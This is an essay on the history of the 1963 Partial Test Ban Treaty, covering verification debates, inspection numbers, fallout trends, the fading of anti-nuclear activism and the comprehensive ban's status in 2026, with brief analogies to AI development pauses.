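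Explanations that replace public opinion with strategy look too simple. The governments had real strategic motives, but they needed a subject on which a small agreement would count as a large achievement, and years of alarm about fallout had provided one. Public pressure therefore probably had the most influence on the kind of treaty they signed. Without it there might also have been no test ban by 1963, but that is a guess, because the superpowers had other reasons to sign. Underground tests cost more, which gave both of them some reason to push poorer rivals into testing that way, and after the Cuban missile crisis the two leaders might have signed almost anything harmless to show that they could agree.

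The case that public pressure explains the treaty's timing is weaker. Pressure helped bring about the 1958 moratorium, when the Soviet halt to testing and the reaction abroad made Eisenhower look isolated. The timing in 1963 depended more on Khrushchev's break with China and on Kennedy's speech. Less of the pressure that mattered came from American marchers than their own histories suggest. Most of it came from Tokyo, New Delhi and London, and from Macmillan, who could raise the issue with the president in person.

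## How rivals who distrusted each other could agree

Kennedy and Khrushchev could both want a test ban and still refuse to sign one, because each expected the other to cheat. A secret test in the atmosphere could hardly go unnoticed, since the debris, pressure wave and radio pulse from an open-air explosion all cross borders and other countries' instruments can detect them. But a deep underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake. The Americans believed they could tell the two apart only by sending inspectors, and Khrushchev believed the inspectors would be spies. The negotiators spent most of five years on this problem.

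### What the experts found at Geneva

Before starting political talks in 1958, the three governments asked scientists whether anyone could police a ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with one Western team facing delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for intelligence officers, describes the four detection methods that both sides accepted.

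| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure waves in air or water | One-kiloton explosions in the air up to 30 km high or more; small ones in the ocean from 10,000 km away | Meteors and volcanoes can look similar; useless underground |
| Radioactive debris | One-kiloton explosions up to 10 km high, from ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 km apart | Takes 5 to 20 days on the ground, or 2 to 5 by aircraft; a deep explosion may release none |
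| Radio pulse | Explosions on or above the ground, at long range | Hard to tell from lightning beyond 1,000 km |
| Seismic waves | Underground explosions | Hard to tell from earthquakes |

A test in the atmosphere produces several of these signals at once. A meteor might imitate the pressure wave and lightning the radio pulse, but no natural event produces fresh fission debris. A deep underground test leaves only the seismic signal.

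Underground tests therefore determined the size of the network. The Western scientists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to tell one-kiloton underground explosions from earthquakes, whereas the Soviet scientists proposed 100. The West then suggested a threshold of five kilotons instead, which reduced its own figure to between 160 and 170. The Soviet figure was 130, but the Soviets accepted the Western number shortly before the conference ended. Each station would need about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the stations would be on Soviet territory.

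Burr and Montford give the usual summary, that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five. In Scoville's less reassuring account, the underground figure meant that the network could recognise about 90 per cent of earthquakes of that size as earthquakes, leaving between 20 and 100 unexplained tremors a year. Instruments alone could not prove that any of them was a bomb, because the government concerned could always call it an earthquake. Inspectors would have to search the area for fresh excavations or recently used mine shafts, and might have to drill hundreds of feet to find radioactive rock.

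The Soviet delegation argued throughout that detecting nuclear tests was easy. One delegate, the Nobel laureate Semenov, suggested that some experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories. But the Soviets gave way on most of the important points. After weeks of delay they agreed that aircraft carrying foreign observers could collect air samples over a country's territory, and they eventually accepted inspection in principle.

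Before the conference, many American delegates suspected a plot to stop Western tests while the Soviet Union continued in secret. Scoville left the conference thinking otherwise. The Soviets had pressed for a network that could detect one kiloton, and a government planning to cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, since the 100 stations the Soviets first proposed could not have detected explosions that small. Scoville also predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught breaking one.

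The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower welcomed the agreement between Soviet and Western experts and offered to negotiate on the basis of their report.

### The moratorium

The testing pause that began in the autumn of 1958 had no treaty and no agreed end. Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume, but said it would hold off voluntarily. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to turning the pause into a treaty, but the U-2 affair ended that attempt. The treaty would have banned every test except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons, which the experts thought too small to monitor reliably. A further moratorium would have covered these smaller tests while scientists worked on better detection.

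Neither government could be certain that the other had stopped testing. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence noticed a small Soviet test. Some American officers claimed the Soviets were already testing in secret, and a panel of scientists that investigated that summer could not tell whether they were. *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament* recommended that the United States start preparing to test again, since the Soviet Union seemed to want a treaty only on terms Washington could not accept.

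On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost at once, without the help of inspectors. The Soviet Union had left the testing moratorium openly, as Scoville predicted, and no one could show that any country had cheated before then.

The Americans had missed the Soviet preparations. The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of a television address by Kennedy, puts the Soviet series at more than 40 tests in two months, after many months of secret work. The United States responded more slowly. Kennedy wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, but the most the Atomic Energy Commission could manage by 15 September was a 2.6-kiloton underground explosion. The United States took nearly eight months to begin testing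 in the atmosphere.

The Soviets had gained a head start because the pause restricted explosions but left both sides free to prepare for them. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium", but inspectors who visited the sites of suspicious tremors would have learned little about preparations for tests in the atmosphere. A pause in AI development would have the same weakness if governments could see the training of new systems but not the preparations for it.

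Kennedy said the government had considered staying ready to resume tests as a precaution, but had found it impossible. Good scientists, he said, would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never take place. At a meeting thirteen months later, in April 1963, William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, remarked that the government used to call it impossible to keep the weapons laboratories active without tests but now said it could be done. Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission thought much was possible. Under the treaty, the United States kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests until Congress ended the programme in 1993. Burr and Montford put the total cost at between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

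The moratorium still kept two hostile governments from testing for almost three years, even though either could have ended it overnight. It lasted while both thought they gained more from the pause than from new bombs. Kennedy was willing to use short pauses afterwards, and in January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada during talks. But *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) ruled out accepting another indefinite pause.

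### Twenty inspections or three

The Soviet negotiators at first wanted a veto over every inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the two sides instead agree on a yearly number of inspections, which would go ahead without a vote. He thought a small number would be enough, because the mere possibility of an inspection would have a "sobering effect". In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year.

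The Americans initially wanted 20 inspections a year. They proposed to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above magnitude 4.75, which implies about 100 such tremors a year in the Soviet Union. By 1961 they would accept as few as 12 inspections, and by the winter of 1962–63 they were asking for eight to ten, though Kennedy authorised Foster to settle for five. The Soviets withdrew their offer in late 1961, then returned to two or three. Khrushchev claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him.

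The American position depended partly on bad data. In January 1959, two months into the talks, the White House's science advisers announced that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. They relied on an Air Force analysis of American underground explosions in 1958. The Soviets were right to object. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that the mistake took years to find. Before the mistake was found, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching a series of small tests.

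Albert Latter, a scientist at RAND, had also worked out how a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a huge cavern. In theory this could weaken the seismic signal 200-fold, so that a 100-kiloton bomb looked like half a kiloton. But hiding even ten kilotons would take a cavern of a million cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 124 metres across. Robert Bacher, the Caltech scientist who reviewed the idea in July 1959, doubted that it was practical but could find no flaw in the theory. By December Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, believed that muffling was much easier than people had thought. He reported that Soviet scientists accepted the idea in private but denied it in public.

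After Kistiakowsky's briefing, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". By the summer of 1962, a research programme called Project Vela had corrected the count of Soviet earthquakes and found better ways to detect explosions. The Soviets said these results made inspection unnecessary, but Kennedy's advisers still wanted some inspections, which they thought would now be easier. In his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962), Kennedy called for an international body with the power to make a limited number of visits.

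Another reason to hold out was that conservatives in the Senate wanted a system that nobody could evade. Eisenhower also liked the idea of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and other American officials said openly that inspections would be useful for intelligence.

Khrushchev's suspicion that inspectors would spy was plausible. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He had more reason to worry after the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had been giving Britain and the United States secrets about that weakness. The Soviets suggested using sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", in place of manned stations. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, was interested but did not believe that the boxes could distinguish a bomb from an earthquake by themselves.

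Secrecy gave the Soviet Union a military advantage that it did not give the United States, which published far more about its own forces. Inspections could therefore harm Soviet security even if the Soviets never cheated, while doing almost no harm to the Americans. This made the Soviet refusal of inspectors weak evidence of an intent to cheat.

### A hundred tremors, three of them bombs

To see what the numbers meant, suppose that instruments record 100 unexplained tremors in a year and that three of them are secret tests. Inspectors visit sites chosen at random, never visit the same one twice, and can always tell whether the tremor there was a test or an earthquake.

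With 20 inspections, the chance of missing all three tests is:

(80 × 79 × 78) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) = 0.508

So the inspectors catch at least one test about 49 per cent of the time. The table's second column gives the same calculation for other numbers.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one test | How many times larger than the gain the loss must be to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
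| 20 | 49% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 32% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 22% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 14% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 9% | 10.3 |

The last column treats cheating as a gamble. Call the chance of being caught *p*, the gain from undetected tests *G*, and the loss from being caught *L*. A government that cares only about the average result will cheat if:

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

With 20 inspections, a loss slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter a violation, but with three, the loss has to be about ten times the gain.

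This makes the American case for 20 inspections look strong, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Inspectors would not have chosen sites at random. American officials expected intelligence to point them to the most likely ones, and the statistician John Tukey was working on how to get the most from each visit. If other evidence narrowed the 100 tremors to 25, with the three tests still among them, eight inspections would catch at least one test 70 per cent of the time, much better than 20 random visits among all 100. If the true number of tremors was 1,715, as Kistiakowsky feared, 20 random inspections would catch a test less than 4 per cent of the time, so the error about Soviet earthquakes made the problem look many times harder than it was.

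The assumption that inspectors always recognise a test is too optimistic. Scoville thought a deep explosion would be very hard to prove even if inspectors visited the right spot. If they recognised only half of the tests they visited, 20 random visits would catch a cheat about 27 per cent of the time instead of 49 per cent.

The chance of discovery also depends on the number of secret tests. A government that needed ten tests to develop a weapon would face about a 90 per cent chance of discovery with 20 perfect inspections, and 27 per cent with three inspections. A single test would often escape notice, but one test is seldom enough to develop a new weapon.

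By early 1963 Kennedy was secretly willing to accept five inspections, and Khrushchev had offered up to three. On these assumptions, five inspections would have had a 14 per cent chance of catching a cheat and three a 9 per cent chance, a difference hardly worth losing a treaty over. But Khrushchev may have felt that he had already taken a political risk by accepting any inspectors, and Kennedy faced senators who thought even eight inspections too few. The two sides had also not settled who would choose the sites or how far the inspectors could travel. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty.

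### How bad was an imperfect treaty?

Christian Herter, who ran the State Department after John Foster Dulles fell ill, told colleagues in March 1959 that they would have to live with an "imperfect" detection system. Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called this a new concept, but others at the meeting said it had been part of the government's thinking since the talks began. Unlike a system meant to catch every violation, one meant to deter could miss a small test and still work, as long as cheating seemed too risky.

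The bet depended on a government's alternatives to secret testing. If the Soviet Union wanted new weapons badly enough, it could leave the treaty and test openly, as it had left the moratorium. A State Department paper written during the moratorium argued against ending it on related grounds. If both sides resumed testing, the Soviets could try to catch up without "the trouble and risk of clandestine tests". Secret testing was attractive mainly because the Americans would still not be testing, but a government that cheated would have to settle for small explosions, pay to hide them and risk discovery.

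McNamara applied the same reasoning to the United States' choice in 1963, saying that the risk without a treaty was greater than the risk with one, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 17, among members of Committee of Principals*. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union could test whatever it liked, at any size, with no danger of getting caught, whereas under a treaty it could at most try a few small tests underground. Critics were therefore wrong to judge the treaty against a world in which nobody cheated.

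McNamara's critics noticed that his argument left out American testing, which could also continue without a treaty. If the Americans obeyed a ban and the Soviets evaded it, the United States could end up worse off than if both had tested freely, even with far fewer tests in total.

### What Teller and the Joint Chiefs feared

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) made that case in an April memorandum to McNamara objecting to a comprehensive ban, which was still American policy. They believed that the Soviet Union could develop important weapons through underground tests too small to detect, including tactical weapons and warheads for shooting down missiles, while the United States obeyed the treaty and fell behind. In their view, if the Soviets alone acquired a working missile defence, they could put much more pressure on the West.

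The Chiefs were also less confident than McNamara that America was ahead. The Soviets had exploded 34 large weapons in their latest series alone, and knew more about the effects of explosions at high altitude. Some leading American scientists thought Soviet designers might have found techniques unknown to the United States. The Chiefs could not say how far the Soviets had got with small weapons, because American instruments could not analyse small tests well, and this uncertainty was a good reason to be careful about giving up American progress.

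The Chiefs wanted any underground ban to start above a fixed seismic threshold, so that the United States could legally conduct any test the Soviets might conduct in secret. Foster argued for leaving the threshold out. If the treaty banned every test, the Soviets would never know exactly how small an explosion the Americans could detect, so they would have to be cautious. The United States could also ask to inspect a tremor of any size. Such a ban would deter a cautious government, but a bold one could find the detection limit by testing and seeing whether anyone complained.

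Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the worry about secret tests was inconsistent with a request Seaborg made at the same meeting. Seaborg wanted a treaty that would let each side set off a few explosions a year of up to 50 kilotons for digging canals and harbours. Wiesner could not see why anyone would accept 50-kiloton Soviet explosions labelled as peaceful and yet be alarmed by tiny secret ones. The physicist Hans Bethe had answered the worry differently in 1958. When Herter asked whether the country needed better small weapons, Bethe said improvements were possible but not critical, because the United States already had weapons "of every type in every yield".

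When Kennedy secured a limited treaty instead, much of the Chiefs' case no longer applied. The treaty let both countries test underground, so a secret Soviet test there would not violate it. Edward Teller's argument still applied. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reports that he told senators the treaty's effect on missile defence was one of the most serious objections to it. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can blind the radars that a missile defence relies on, and engineers could not fully reproduce this underground. The Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviets' recent high-altitude tests had been more sophisticated than the American ones, so a ban might preserve a Soviet lead. According to Time, Teller called signing the treaty a mistake and said that ratifying it would be a much bigger one.

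Kennedy had made much the same argument. In March 1962 he said that American research had reached the point where it needed tests in every environment, and gave missile defence as an example. The United States had since carried out its own series of atmospheric tests, which weakened that argument, but Teller could still ask why Kennedy was now willing to stop.

McNamara's best answer was that the treaty would slow the Soviets down more. The journalist I. F. Stone, in The New York Review of Books, quotes him telling senators that underground testing was more difficult and expensive, and that the United States had substantially more experience of it, so a ban on other tests would "at least retard Soviet progress". Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today* reports that he also put the American arsenal at "tens of thousands" of warheads. State Department analysts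 had concluded in 1962 that Soviet missile defences could protect at most a few key places, such as Moscow, and that American missiles could get past them with decoys. Teller himself thought a workable defence would probably cost $50 billion.

McNamara went through the treaty with the Joint Chiefs point by point for several days. According to Stone's source, a memoir by the Pentagon's former press chief, they came to accept that unlimited testing was letting the Soviet Union narrow the gap. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, still thought the treaty had net military disadvantages but was willing to go along with it now that the negotiators had initialled it. Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, opposed it, as NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* reports. The directors of the two American weapons laboratories were split, with Norris Bradbury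 of Los Alamos speaking for the treaty and John Foster of Livermore against it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then backed the treaty by 16 votes to 1.

The critics had a real case against a comprehensive ban, particularly while nobody knew how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Their case against the limited ban was weaker, because they could show that the United States would lose some knowledge about high-altitude explosions, but not that this knowledge was worth more than stopping the Soviets' largest tests.

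### A ban that needed no inspectors

In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev an atmospheric test ban that each country would verify using only its own instruments, which met his objection to inspectors. He still refused it, having just started his own test series, and he kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963. One drawback for him was that the Americans had more experience of testing underground.

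Even in June, Kennedy's advisers saw little chance of a comprehensive treaty and were not sure that Khrushchev would accept a limited one. Khrushchev showed that he would in his Berlin speech of 2 July. When Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham met him in Moscow on 15 July, they raised the comprehensive ban anyway and offered safeguards against espionage. Khrushchev replied that this was like a cat promising not to eat mice, and withdrew even the two or three inspections he had previously offered. The negotiators then turned to the limited ban and finished negotiating it in ten days.

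The negotiators avoided the argument about earthquakes, caverns and inspections by leaving underground tests out. Khrushchev would not have to admit foreign inspectors, and Kennedy did not have to trust him, because American instruments could detect a Soviet test in the air or the sea from outside the country. The treaty's boundary was the surface of the earth, which anyone could understand. The abandoned 1960 plan had also tried to ban only what the two sides could check, but it set the boundary at a seismic magnitude, which depended on measurements that the scientists disputed.

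The treaty also banned tests in outer space, where detection was weakest. The Geneva experts had not discussed explosions millions of kilometres away, and Teller had been warning about "interplanetary" tests since 1958. The United States launched its first satellites designed to look for them in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect. At first, the ban was protected mostly by the extreme difficulty and expense of such a test, and by the fact that a government that wanted to hide a small explosion could legally do it underground.

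One of the harder arguments in Moscow was about how a country could leave the treaty. The White House needed an exit to satisfy the Senate, and wanted the text to mention nuclear explosions, with China in mind. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused. Under the compromise, a country could withdraw over "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty if it gave three months' notice, compared with the one day the Soviet Union had given when it ended the moratorium.

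## What the treaty stopped and what it left alone

Neither superpower used the treaty's exit clause, and neither openly tested a weapon above ground again. Both kept building bombs and tested them underground for almost three more decades. The treaty did a great deal to reduce fallout but much less to reduce the danger of nuclear war. People still disagree about whether it helped later attempts to reduce that danger or made them harder by calming the public.

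### Strontium-90 after 1963

The superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere by the end of 1962, months before they signed the treaty, so the treaty did not cause the first improvements. The US Federal Radiation Council's *Revised fallout estimates for 1964-1965 and verification of the 1963 predictions* (1964) found that iodine-131 had disappeared from milk by May 1963.

Strontium-90 lasted much longer because so much of it was still in the stratosphere. The atmosphere held 6.6 million curies in January 1963 and 4.3 million a year later, and the council expected 2.9 million in January 1965. Most of the strontium that left the atmosphere had landed on the ground. In the wetter parts of the United States, about 45 millicuries fell on each square mile in 1963, and the council forecast 30 for 1964 and 15 for 1965. It expected food to be slightly more contaminated in 1964, since people would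 still be eating grain from the 1963 harvest. A few measurements in the wetter regions showed about 7 strontium units in babies' new bone in 1963, compared with about 2 in young children in January 1955. The council thought the health risk was too small to justify changing what people ate.

*Strontium-90 in food and bone from fallout*, an undated study probably from the early 1980s, reports that daily strontium-90 intake from a typical New York diet fell by 84 per cent, from 1.1 becquerels (decays per second) in 1963 and 1964 to 0.18. Radioactive decay would have removed only about 38 per cent in 20 years, so most of the drop came from less fresh fallout on crops. The level in adult bone peaked in 1965 at about 2.3 strontium units and had halved by the time of the study. *Nuclear contamination sources in surface air of Finnish Lapland in 1965–2011* reports that strontium-90 in the air of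 northern Finland decreased from 1965 onwards and was too faint to detect after the summer of 1986.

The treaty's contribution was to stop the superpowers from resuming atmospheric tests, though nobody can count how many later rounds of testing it prevented. Burr and Montford note that Kennedy had already promised, in his American University speech in June 1963, not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. But that was another informal pause, and the previous one had ended with the largest explosions in history. Helsinki children born in 1963 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1960.

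France and China still tested in the atmosphere. France exploded 50 weapons over the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and 1974, and China exploded 23 between October 1964 and 1980. To win France over, Kennedy had offered to look for ways to make its atmospheric tests unnecessary, but President Charles de Gaulle replied that conditions on such help would be "incompatible with sovereignty". Kennedy's arms control agency had wrongly predicted that a ban would pressure both countries into stopping early.

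These 73 tests took place over 16 years, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958. The number of tests is a crude measure of fallout because their sizes varied so much. But strontium-90 in American food and Finnish air fell a long way during those 16 years, so the three countries that signed in Moscow had clearly been causing most of the fallout.

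### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their formal opinion of the treaty on 12 August 1963, a week after the signing. They thought the Soviet Union was ahead in testing very large weapons, and they worried that "euphoria" would make the West less vigilant. They also expected the treaty to widen the split between Moscow and Beijing and to make international politics more stable. On balance they supported it, provided that the United States did four things:

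1. run an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
2. maintain its weapons laboratories, so that the technology kept improving;
3. stay ready to test in the atmosphere again if national security required it;
4. get better at detecting what other countries were doing.

Carl Kaysen, who worked on the treaty in Kennedy's White House, later said the Chiefs had charged a "high price". The first two conditions committed the United States to developing new weapons for as long as the treaty lasted. Under the third, it kept facilities in Nevada, in Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific for 30 years. Only the fourth helped to enforce the treaty. Officials planned new monitoring stations in Scandinavia, East Asia and the southern hemisphere, along with satellites. Adrian Fisher of the arms control agency thought the satellites would discourage cheating just by being in orbit.

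McNamara told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the treaty would secure America a lead in nuclear know-how that Moscow could never match. He had a reason to exaggerate, because Adenauer was annoyed that nobody had consulted him, but such a lead would certainly have required more tests.

### How underground testing became routine

An atmospheric test series was a public event. The navy sent ships to the Pacific, the president had to approve the series and answer for it, and newspapers printed pictures of the cloud. For an underground test, crews in Nevada lowered a bomb down a shaft, sealed the hole and collected the results through cables. Most of the public had nothing to look at. The laboratories had a permanent site and a promise from the government that the work would continue. Kennedy had put off his atmospheric series for months, partly because he worried about public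 reaction. Underground tests raised few worries of that kind unless they leaked radioactive material.

Boyer writes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. This comparison is weaker evidence against the treaty than it seems, because a moratorium covered almost three of the earlier five years. The long-run figures are stronger evidence, because the United States conducted most of its tests after the August 1963 treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), there have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American.

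The Soviet Union did the same. In its last test, on 24 October 1990, it set off eight nuclear charges with a combined force of 70 kilotons at an Arctic site, according to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*.

Arsenals grew too. McNamara put the American one at "tens of thousands" of warheads in 1963. The world total later reached 70,000 before falling, according to Wittner's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. The peak came in the 1980s, more than 20 years after the treaty. These totals also understate the change, because American engineers learned to put up to 16 separately aimed warheads on one missile. The first agreement to limit the superpowers' long-range missiles, in 1972, capped launchers but not the number of warheads on each.

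The treaty restricted weapons development a little. Tests had to move underground, where nobody could explode a 50-megaton bomb, and designers found it harder to study what a nuclear explosion does at high altitude. But the treaty mostly moved testing without reducing it, and a badly aimed rule on AI might do the same.

### Why the movement faded

In February 1962 about 5,000 students went to Washington to demonstrate and lobby for nuclear disarmament. The Student Peace Union, founded in 1959, drew hundreds of delegates to its conventions in those years, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. American magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had noticed the change of mood by January 1964.

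Boyer's best-known figures come from opinion polls, in which 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1965. He cites two polling sources, so the questions may have differed. A question about the most urgent problem also can't show whether people had stopped worrying about one problem or now considered another more urgent. A 1969 Gallup poll is more informative because people could name two or three problems. Sixty-three per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

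Boyer rejects two popular explanations for the collapse of interest as insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to contemplate. Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both pressures existed before and after 1963, so neither can explain why interest collapsed when it did. Boyer offers five explanations of his own, and the table adds roughly when each could have begun to matter.

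| Explanation | How it reduced concern | When it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| The danger seemed smaller | Treaties and calmer relations with Moscow looked like progress | Autumn 1963 |
| The bomb became less immediate | Fallout left the news, civil defence drills declined, and jargon hid what the weapons did | Autumn 1963 |
| Nuclear power improved the atom's image | Officials promised cheap electricity and medical advances | Mid-1960s |
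| Strategy became obscure and reassuring | Experts took over the debate and argued that the threat of retaliation would prevent war | During the 1960s, most publicly around 1967 |
| Vietnam and the New Left drew activists away | Protesters turned to a war that was killing people already, and to poverty and civil rights | From autumn 1963, mainly after 1965 |

The Student Peace Union collapsed in spring 1964, too early for nuclear power or theories of deterrence to explain it. Vietnam explains some of it, since a student group at the University of Wisconsin dropped the nuclear issue in autumn 1963 to organise a rally against American involvement there. But the large escalation of the war was still more than a year away. The remaining explanations are that the nuclear danger seemed smaller and less immediate, and the treaty contributed to both.

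There is also direct evidence that the treaty itself reassured activists. Students for a Democratic Society, which became the main organisation of the student New Left, published a manifesto soon after governments announced the agreement. It cited the test ban as a sign that officials in Washington wanted to avoid nuclear war and could be relied on to do so. The students therefore turned to other abuses of American power. They did so also because many of them disliked SANE, which had excluded communists and preferred famous sponsors to mass protest, and because their organisers found that people in poor neighbourhoods cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

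SANE survived by shifting its focus from nuclear weapons to the Vietnam War. The agenda for its July 1966 board meeting was mostly about Vietnam, with disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of weapons grouped together under item 9. In 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

People lost interest only partly because the fallout ended. Fear of war had always been far more common than fear of fallout, and the American and Soviet governments were getting on better after the Cuban missile crisis. Boyer accepts that this gave Americans some reason to feel safer, although both arsenals were still growing. The Chiefs had worried that a treaty would make the public less wary of the Soviet Union, and people seem to have become less worried about the bombs as well.

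### Did success use up the pressure?

The case against the treaty as a model for campaigners is that fallout gave ordinary people a personal reason to oppose nuclear weapons, and the treaty took that reason away while leaving the weapons in place. Bernard Feld, a physicist and arms control specialist at MIT, wrote in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". Even Wittner, who thinks public pressure produced the treaty, agrees that pressure to stop the remaining tests declined once fallout was no longer a major concern.

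That seems right about the pressure, but Feld's conclusion also depends on what governments would have done if people had stayed angry. Nine years of protest before 1963 had not settled the argument over inspections, and by March 1962 most Americans supported new tests in the atmosphere. If Kennedy had held out for a comprehensive ban, there might well have been no treaty and much more strontium-90 from continued atmospheric testing.

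Wittner replies that the partial ban showed that arms control was possible and made relations between the superpowers less hostile, which opened the way to later treaties. The most important was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and those with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Its preamble cites the 1963 treaty's aim of ending all nuclear tests. Kennedy's arms control agency had expected a test ban to make further arms control measures easier, and a forecast is better evidence than a connection noticed afterwards.

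Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared might have them in the 1970s. But the number might have stayed low without the test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. McNamara told Kennedy in February 1963 that many countries able to build nuclear weapons probably wouldn't, because of the cost and the likely international pressure. Boyer also points out that the early signatories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not include the countries most likely to build a bomb.

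### The comprehensive ban in late 2026

After the Cold War, the main nuclear powers stopped testing one by one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the kind of ban the negotiators had originally wanted, opened for signature in September 1996, 33 years after the 1963 treaty. President Bill Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Republican senators argued that the treaty would make the US arsenal harder to modernise and that other countries would cheat, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

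By late 2026, 188 countries had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, but it was still not in force. It needs ratification by all 44 countries that had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them when it was drafted, and Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* counts 35 ratifications among them. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

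Governments have mostly behaved as if the ban were binding. Robert Floyd, who runs the organisation set up to enforce it, writes in *Less testing was a choice* that there have been fewer than a dozen tests since 1996. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. The organisation's stations can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT, a tenth of the size that the Geneva experts of 1958 had hoped to police underground. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that about 250 experts rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia in November 2026, with 150 tonnes of equipment. Real inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. Poor detection was the main American objection in Kennedy's day, but instruments can now find much smaller explosions, so detection alone can hardly explain why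 so many nuclear powers still refuse to be bound.

The habit of not testing is also under strain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered American tests to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary quickly denied that any were planned, and none had followed by late September 2026. The United States has since accused China of a very small test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive and says nobody has independently confirmed the accusations against China or similar ones against Russia. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that both countries deny testing. In November a Russian envoy called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

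The limits on arsenals have weakened more than the limits on testing. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) quotes the president of the UN General Assembly as saying that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that he expects the number to grow.

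### Evidence that would favour either reading

Government records from after 1963 could help settle whether the treaty used up public pressure. Feld's view would gain support if American or Soviet officials wrote that they could turn down a comprehensive ban because voters, or people abroad, no longer cared. Polls that repeated one question through 1963 and 1964 could also support it if they showed that concern about tests fell sharply while fear of war did not. Wittner's reading would look stronger if diplomats in the non-proliferation talks relied on agreements reached in Moscow, or if countries gave up nuclear weapons partly because the superpowers had accepted a limit themselves.

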